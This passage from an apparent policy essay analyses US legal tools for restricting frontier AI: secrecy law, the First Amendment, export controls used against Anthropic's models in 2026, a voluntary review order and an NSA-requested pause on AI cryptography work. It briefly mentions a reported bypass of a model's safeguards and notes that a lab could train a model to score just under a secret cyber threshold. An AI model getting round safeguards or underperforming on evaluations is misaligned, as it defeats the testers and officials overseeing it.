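| Atomic Energy Act | Possibly covered, if users could retrieve nuclear weapons information from them | Covered only if it includes such information | Covered only if a flaw reveals such information, for example about how a warhead works |
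| Invention Secrecy Act | Not covered without a patent application | Covered if it is in a patent application | Not covered, though a patent application for a new method of finding flaws could be |

### The H-bomb article

A law that makes information secret may still conflict with the First Amendment. American courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication rather than punishing it afterward, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the government tried to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused to block publication. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Lawyers now often treat that phrase as the test for whether a prior restraint is allowed.

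The government had more success in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public sources, and The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to print his article. The government argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". In March a trial judge issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily barred publication. About six months later a Wisconsin newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article.

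No higher court ever reviewed the injunction, so it does not bind other judges. It also supports the born-secret rule less than it appears to, because, as Secrecy News points out, the dispute was about secrets the government already had, which Morland had reconstructed, and not about a new discovery. SILEX was a new discovery, but its owners gave in. The courts have therefore never decided whether the government can suppress a new private discovery against its owner's wishes, which a secrecy law for AI would have to do.

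Secrecy orders on patents are almost as untested. Nestor thinks they may be unconstitutional prior restraints, but private inventors receive few of them and face legal obstacles to challenging an order while it is in force.

### Papers and weights

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the resulting weights. People write algorithms, read them and discuss them with colleagues, whereas weights are trillions of machine instructions that nobody reads to learn what someone thinks. A research paper has a stronger claim to protection than an algorithm because its purpose is to tell other people something.

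Arguments about whether model weights are protected speech rely partly on a case about encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel treated source code, which programmers write and read, as protected speech, but did not extend its ruling to object code, which computers run. Weights are closer to object code. But the panel's decision never became binding, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software is speech.

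A lab could reply that a language model differs from most machines because its function is to produce words. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a model. A ban on releasing weights would therefore take away a tool for speech, and a court might count that in the lab's favour. The lab would probably still lose, because courts have often upheld restrictions on software when the government's aim was to control what the software did. In 2001, for example, an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, even though it accepted that code can be speech.

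A licensing system for weights would also be easier to defend than a ban on papers. Courts can accept a licensing system even where it restricts speech, if the rules are clear, the agency decides promptly, the applicant can go to court and the government must justify a refusal. A ban on publishing a paper would have to meet something like Stewart's test.

A list of zero-days is plain text, so it is more like a paper than like model weights. But if it describes unrepaired flaws in the control systems of power stations, an attacker could use it the day it appeared. A paper on training methods would help an attacker only after months of work and heavy spending on computing, so publishing the list comes much closer to causing direct and immediate damage. A judge might therefore be most willing to block publication of the list, even though it is ordinary speech. The government would have to act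 fast, because labelling something secret does not stop a publisher. The government has to obtain a court order before publication or prosecute afterwards, and a trial can expose more of the secret.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 the US government wanted to limit the publication of two scientific papers but had no clear power to do so. Both papers were about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The National Institutes of Health had funded both projects, but the grants did not make the results government property.

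In December 2011 an official advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions of Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could only advise, but the editors were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to get the full papers to researchers who needed them, such as those monitoring wild birds for dangerous mutations. Nobody produced a workable system for deciding who should get them. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and voted for full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared within three months. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to apply for an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*, and granted it.

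The government got a delay of several months by asking. Eight years earlier, the Congressional Research Service (2003) had noted that professional groups were starting to develop their own limits on publishing sensitive work. The government would have less influence over an AI lab than it had over the flu researchers, because the lab does not depend on public grants. But it has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret, and may welcome an official request to do so.

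### A nuclear-style secrecy law for AI

Mark and Scher also examine whether Congress could give AI research the treatment that the Atomic Energy Act gives nuclear research. The case for such a law depends on five premises:

1. Some research results make dangerous models much easier to build.
2. Keeping those results secret would delay the people who might misuse them.
3. Existing law cannot keep them secret.
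4. Officials can define the results clearly enough for researchers to know what they may publish.
5. The delay is worth what secrecy costs.

If all five hold, Congress should make such results secret from the moment of discovery, whoever makes them.

The claim about existing law is the easiest to accept because the table above supports it. An agency could not fill the gap on its own, because courts would expect Congress to authorise such a large new power. It is also plausible that some results are dangerous. Mark and Scher compare chips to the nuclear material in a bomb and better algorithms to nuclear science.

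**Rediscovery.** The best historical evidence that secrecy can delay a rival comes from 1940, when physicists outside Germany agreed to withhold some of their results. One unpublished measurement showed that carbon would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

AI researchers seem to repeat each other's discoveries faster. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. If two American labs can do this at about the same time, a Chinese lab may not be far behind. Still, VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work, and China would gain little from stealing a discovery it was about to make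 itself. Secrecy might keep such a discovery from rivals for months, but probably not for decades.

The nuclear comparison also makes secrecy look more effective than it would be for AI. Readers of Morland's article could not build a bomb because they had no plutonium. A leaked training method can help people get more out of chips they already own, so an AI secrecy law would have to work without a similar material barrier unless the government also restricted chips.

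The Atomic Energy Act can define its secrets by topic because bomb design is a fairly distinct subject, but cyber capability in AI is not. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general improvements. A law covering only research on hacking would therefore have missed the work that produced the model, and extending it to the general improvements would make most frontier research secret.

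A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes that broad approach. Article VIII restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make them more capable or efficient, as well as research on better AI chips and on kinds of AI beyond machine learning. Because any fixed list would become outdated, the treaty gives an international body the power to change what is restricted. According to a note to the text, AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016, does not fit neatly into the stages developers now use to describe their work.

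An American agency would struggle to revise its definition quickly enough. By Mark and Scher's figures, an ordinary major regulation can spend 90 days in a first White House review, 60 days open to public comment and another 90 days in a final review. That is nearly eight months, not counting the time to write the regulation. At the rate Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would roughly triple in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure, but that would also remove most of the public's chance to object to the definition.

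**Foreign staff.** Many researchers at American labs are not US citizens, and non-citizens cannot normally get a security clearance. A secrecy law that required one would shut some of them out of their own projects, and they could take what they knew to a lab abroad. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes clearances that the NSA proposed in December 2026 for AI cryptography work, which would raise the same problem in a smaller field. The government could grant exceptions. It found a way to work with the Australian developers of SILEX, but that was a single project with one friendly country.

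**Outside scrutiny.** Secret research gets fewer checks. The German physicists kept their mistaken measurement of carbon partly because nobody who knew better had published a correction. A lab that could not discuss its methods could also miss its own errors, including errors about whether a model is safe. Outside testers such as SecureBio catch some of these errors, so a secrecy law would have to give them access to the model, and each tester would need a security clearance.

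Secrecy would hurt defenders too. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that technology companies and independent experts think controls on research would damage national security. The companies have a commercial interest in saying so, but their argument is sound where a result reveals a weakness that others can repair. If the law restricted a new method of finding flaws to a few cleared organisations, the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software could not use it, and an attacker who rediscovered the method would find flaws in that software still unrepaired.

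## Blocking access through export controls

Secrecy law doesn't stop a lab from selling access to a model it trained with its own money, but export controls can, because they cover unclassified private products. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used these controls to bar foreign nationals everywhere from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

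### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exports of dual-use products, civilian products that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", which broadly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

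Most exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS publishes a list of sensitive items and the countries for which each needs a licence. Other rules depend only on the user, so a company may not knowingly sell even an ordinary laptop to a Chinese military intelligence unit without a licence.

US export law can apply to a transfer within the country. If a lab in San Francisco gives controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, so sharing the same file with an engineer who has a green card is not a deemed export.

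BIS normally adds an item to its list by publishing a rule. It can act faster by privately sending one company an is-informed letter, which requires a licence for a named export from then on. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The company can apply for a licence but can't make the export until BIS grants one. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

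### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

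Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's requirement that Anthropic obtain a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered transfers to the company's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

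Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer against the government. Anthropic shut off both models worldwide that evening and left its older ones running. Keeping the two models on only for American companies would not have solved the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that many companies build models into internal tools, so a foreign employee who used such a tool would be using the model too.

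Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about it. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government.

On Friday 26 June Lutnick partly relented. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Fable 5 stayed blocked, so the more dangerous version came back first, presumably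 because officials could choose who got it.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on release protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, quote Lutnick's warning that Commerce might reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

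*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists Anthropic's commitments under the settlement in more detail. Anthropic would give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also set aside staff for joint research and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing. The company had trained a new filter that stopped the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often.

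### Reasons and replies

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest early account of the government's reasons. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the bypass, which made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and sent the letter as a last resort after it refused.

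Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, discussed the decision with Congress in July. Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler replied that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, does the technical assessments.

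Anthropic responded on the first evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over such a finding was disproportionate. It argued that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially stop all new releases. However, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

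Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including some from competitors, and found that they could produce the results in the Amazon report without any bypass. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it is specific enough for others to repeat, and the government has published nothing to contradict it. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

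The government would have had a stronger argument if it had cited the more general risk of a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic itself thought that someone would probably find one eventually. However, officials could have raised this risk before the release, when the government helped to test the safeguards, and it applies to every comparable model.

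The order was poorly suited to the stated danger because it restricted only foreigners, and an American criminal can exploit a weak safeguard as easily as a foreign one. The weakness in Fable 5's safeguards also did not explain why Commerce blocked Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Concern about those partners explains it better. Semafor reported that US officials thought Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

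Some observers suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, because Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which counts against that suspicion, although OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, did not receive an order.

### A model as technology

Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 act, covers emerging technologies essential to national security and allows interim controls on them. Section 744.22(b) of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China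 and Russia.

A model may not legally count as "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not name that item. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had never before treated a whole model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of some models on the control list, under the heading for technology, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

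This objection does more damage to the ground based on Section 4817, which covers only technology, than to the one based on Section 744.22, which covers any item under the regulations, including software. Commerce could therefore use Section 744.22 for a model that is merely a program. But calling the model a program would weaken the part of the order that applied inside the United States, because a deemed export requires technology or source code, and the regulations leave out object code, the form that computers run.

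Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be controlling, with quite different results:

| What the government treats as the export | Fit with existing law | Whom the control would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good | Foreign staff who can handle the file, and data centres abroad |
| Answers that help someone build or use a cyber weapon | Arguable | Foreign users who receive such answers |
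| Any use of the running model | Weak | Every foreign user |

An order limited to the weights would have had a solid legal basis but would not have affected ordinary customers, because the weights never leave the servers that run the model. Such an order could also have kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from fixing the problem that worried the government. The second theory requires evidence that dangerous answers get past the filters, which was disputed. Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, so it depended mostly on the third theory.

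### Access as an export

BIS told companies in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving foreigners access to software over the internet is not an export if they never receive the software or its underlying technology. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the deemed-export rule, which covers only a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that letting a foreigner see an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" does not count. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the design or the source code.

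Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal the model itself, because a developer can collect huge numbers of them and train another model on them. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing it to Claude. But the essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat handing over object code as a deemed export. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation should likewise not make a model's answers a release.

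The comparison is persuasive for a customer asking ordinary questions. It is less persuasive for an account that sends millions of questions in a pattern designed to copy the model, and Commerce could probably have defended an order against such accounts. Courts would not have to accept Commerce's broader view, because since 2024 they have not deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. They give more weight to a reading the agency has held consistently, which here is the one that favours the lab.

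The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending in the Senate, would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items as well as exports of them. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). Lawmakers were mainly concerned about Chinese companies that rent American chips through the cloud because they cannot buy them.

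The bill suggests that its supporters doubted whether BIS already had this power. Judges give such evidence limited weight, because Congress can pass a law merely to settle a dispute over existing law. The bill might not have supported the June order anyway. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the House version requires a finding that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS considers the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure services too narrow even for controlling rented chips.

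### A country rule applied to everyone

Section 744.22 deals with military intelligence in named countries, but Lutnick applied it to everyone who was not an American citizen or permanent resident. A Norwegian hospital and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic each needed a licence.

The government's answer would depend on the word "diversion". A ban on Chinese users alone would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in a third country or use a false location. That is a fair reason to control resellers, unverified accounts and partners with Chinese links, but a poor one to require a licence for people whose identity Anthropic had already checked, such as its own employees. BIS also has the power to restrict only "specific exports", which is hard to read as covering all exports to all foreigners.

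Before Section 4817 applies to a technology, several agencies must jointly identify it as essential to national security, after a period for public comment. The section has no list of countries. The congressional letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether Commerce had followed the required process, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

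Kessler told the House committee in July that the June letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. That is a reasonable position on section 744.22, which lets BIS inform a company directly but covers only some countries. Section 4817 applies worldwide but requires a procedure, and it mentions informing a company as a form of interim control only for technology that officials have already identified. Lutnick combined the two powers, but neither supports an immediate worldwide ban.

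Commerce could also have used a separate rule that restricts Americans from providing services that support military intelligence in the listed countries, whether or not the service is an export. For a wider ban, BIS could have used a temporary category for sensitive items that are not yet on its list. In January 2020 it published a rule, applying to every company, that put AI software for analysing satellite images in that category and required a licence for every country except Canada. Mayer Brown suggests using the same category for frontier models.

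### The lawsuit

Legion, which had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was essential to its product, and that the order exceeded the 2018 act. Legion also argued that the model was exempt as "informational materials". This argument was weaker because that exemption is in IEEPA, the sanctions law, and the export regulations have no equivalent.

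The regulations exclude software that its owner has published, and the Harvard essay considers this exclusion a plausible defence for Anthropic. But Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 without letting the public copy it, so the defence would fit an open-weight model much better.

Legion might have struggled to challenge the decision even with good arguments on remote access. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but a clear excess is hard to prove when the law on remote access is uncertain.

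Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records. No judge had ruled on Commerce's legal theory, so the department could use it again.

### The intrusion software rules

Governments had tried once before to control hacking tools through export law. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items, and each state controls those items under its own law. In December 2013, after reports that repressive governments were using European spyware against activists, the members added items related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections to take or alter data, or to make a program follow outside instructions.

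The controls covered products specially designed to create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not cover intrusion software itself, so people could still take infected laptops abroad.

Security researchers largely accepted restrictions on spyware companies but objected to the last item, because a report that explains how to exploit a flaw also explains how to develop intrusion software. When BIS proposed an American version in May 2015, it received nearly 300 comments, most of them critical. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might need a licence to tell the company. Under the deemed-export rule, someone might also need a licence to discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google said it could need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. That year, HP stopped sponsoring a hacking contest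 in Tokyo because of legal difficulties created by Japan's version of the controls.

BIS abandoned the proposal and went back to the other members. In December 2017 the members excluded technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and narrowed the wording on products to tools that control an attack. The American rule took effect in March 2022, with a licence exception that allows most exports of these tools to most countries. Exporters still need a licence to sell to many government buyers in countries of concern, and for any sale where they know that the buyer plans an unauthorised attack.

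The narrowed rules would be hard to apply to Mythos 5, even if remote access counted as an export. Anthropic says the model's predecessor gained its hacking skills from general training, so it is hard to call such a model "specially designed" to create attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber comes closer to fitting that description. A list based on developers' intent would therefore restrict the specialised tool but miss the general model with similar abilities.

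More than eight years passed between the Wassenaar decision and the American rule. No government could wait that long to control a model that a competitor may match within weeks. But the delay gave researchers time to explain how the first draft would have harmed defenders. Lutnick's order had no exception for defensive work until the annex of 26 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers publicly objected to the order's harm to such work.

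### Whether the order was a requisition

Under the strict definition, the order of 12 June was denial rather than requisition, despite the broad shutdown that followed, because Anthropic kept the weights and could have continued serving Americans if it had been able to identify them.

The exemption of 26 June came closer to requisition, because government agencies were among the institutions that could use Mythos 5 while the public could not use either model. But nobody ordered Anthropic to serve those agencies, and it wanted to serve them, the private companies on the same list, and everyone Lutnick had left out.

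The settlement of 30 June is harder to classify because the state obtained something. Anthropic promised early access to future models and computing power for government research while its two best products were under a ban. Commerce would have needed a law on compelled supply or requisition to order the company to provide these things, and the 2018 act is neither. Anthropic says the commitments partly continued earlier cooperation, and it may have offered some of them anyway. But a company whose products are banned does not agree as freely as an ordinary seller, and no statute set what the government could ask for or what it should pay.

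When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next lab come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

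## Voluntary review and government requests

Ten days before the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an executive order inviting labs to show their models to the government. Over the next six months, without issuing formal orders, officials persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of one model and asked three companies to pause research on breaking encryption. The companies had their own reasons to agree, but they had also seen what happened when Anthropic refused a request.

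### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Section 3 is the core of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a process for reviewing models with advanced cyber capabilities.

Clause (a) requires a classified set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities, with a threshold score. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model exceeds the threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model". Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab could learn that its model is covered without learning why. The secrecy is sensible because a lab that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats labs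 alike.

Clause (b) requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A lab could ask whether a model still in development is covered. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. According to press coverage cited in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, officials originally planned 90 days but cut the period to win over a sceptical industry.

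The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, although some of that coverage described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model to themselves. If the partner stage lasted twelve days, as it did for GPT-5.6, the public would wait six weeks in total, and a lab could lose its whole lead over a rival that is a few weeks behind.

The order also leaves open what the government may do with a model during its 30 days. Officials could test it for dangers, or use it to search for zero-days in foreign systems unless the agreed rules on use forbid that. The same agencies have an interest in both. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump signed a memorandum three days after the order that directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced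 models broadly available to their staff. As long as the lab agrees freely, it is in effect lending the model to the government, and the order mentions no payment.

Under the last part of clause (b), the lab and the government choose the trusted partners jointly. The order does not define "trusted partner" or specify who decides if the two sides disagree. Section 2 gives some idea of the intended users, since it directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Just Security's analysis warns that the government and a lab could keep a model within this circle indefinitely. It also suggests that leading labs might like the arrangement because they, unlike smaller competitors, help write the rules.

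Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies have under other laws, including the export powers that Commerce used ten days later. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 40 days or leaked its details, the lab would need a contract or another law to sue them.

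The Congressional Research Service notes that the review may miss some models because labs can decline to take part. It also notes that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, adds in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that several senators wrote to ask for details. Tucker (2026) reported on 5 August in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy while technology companies proposed ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts.

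The framework's text was still secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most to Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on labs for access. OpenAI let the institute run the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra that it published in December, so the framework evidently does not prevent all sharing, but it might still restrict access before release.

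A lab that has not seen the framework cannot know what it would be volunteering for, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials follow the framework.

### OpenAI's restricted release

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026, but after it showed the government the model and its launch plans, officials asked it to start with a small group. The Center for American Progress quotes the company's announcement of a limited preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman posted that this was "bad news" and that the company was working to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

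The procedure resembled clause (b), with early access for the government and then a stage for selected partners. But the framework was not due until 1 August, so officials were asking OpenAI to follow rules that did not yet exist. Officials have not made public how they chose twelve days or what they learned in that time.

The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI agreed because it had noticed what the government did to Anthropic. The timing supports this, since Commerce had blocked Anthropic's models two weeks earlier and Fable 5 was still off the market on the day of OpenAI's preview. A company deciding that week whether to refuse a request could see that its own models might be blocked too.

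OpenAI may also have agreed partly on principle. Just Security's analysis quotes an OpenAI executive who said in early June that no lab should make release decisions unilaterally and that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. The delay also hurt OpenAI less than usual, because Fable 5 was unavailable for the first five days. Still, Altman's "bad news" remark makes it unlikely that OpenAI wanted the restriction. The remark is also evidence against the idea that leading labs prefer to restrict their models to a privileged group, at least when they have a product ready to sell.

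### The pause in cryptography research

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on such problems. The labs had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. This account comes from VandeHei's Axios article on the NSA's "secret scramble", which interstice (2026) copied to the forum LessWrong.

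Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, dates the start of Anthropic's pause to October and says Google almost stopped its research in November. OpenAI's pause became public on 30 November through The Information, a technology news site, and on 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' sources said all three companies had stopped at the agency's request, while VandeHei thought it unclear whether all of them had.

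On 2 December the NSA and technology companies warned that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than previously believed. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which can resist attacks by quantum computers, and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. They also intended to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

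The statement defends testing models for these skills because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act", and warns that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It does not mention a pause, but it looks like a polite objection to the NSA's request.

On 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA had shared three proposals with AI companies:

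- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- Labs would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.

Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them. The proposal on users is closest to what the labs were already doing. The clearances would be the hardest to impose, because the executive order on classified information does not cover findings from research that a lab funds itself. Unless Congress passed a new law, the NSA would need the labs' consent or help from another agency, most likely Commerce. One of Reuters' sources said some cryptographers from other countries feared that officials would classify their work and then forbid them to see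 it.

With a first look, the NSA would have to choose between warning the public about a new weakness and using it to spy before anyone repaired it, because the agency both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes. In this case it warned the public, and sooner than the companies expected, according to VandeHei. A rule that relied on the NSA to warn the public every time would need some outside check.

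On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Altman said officials were right to decide who sees encryption work and when. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

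The harm done by the pause depends on how fast those foreign companies are. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applied to code-breaking, the pause would already have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. But a pause also leaves less for China to steal, which was one reason intelligence officials wanted it. The NSA tried a milder measure around 1980, when it reviewed cryptographers' papers before publication under a voluntary arrangement, but it did not ask whole companies to stop working.

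### Models held back, and a threat

According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei does not name the models or explain how officials stopped them. The claim is more credible than it would be from a critic, because VandeHei thinks the secret cooperation on encryption is good governance and describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for weaknesses.

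The White House gave the informal system some structure on 29 September, when Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump later called the accord "morally binding".

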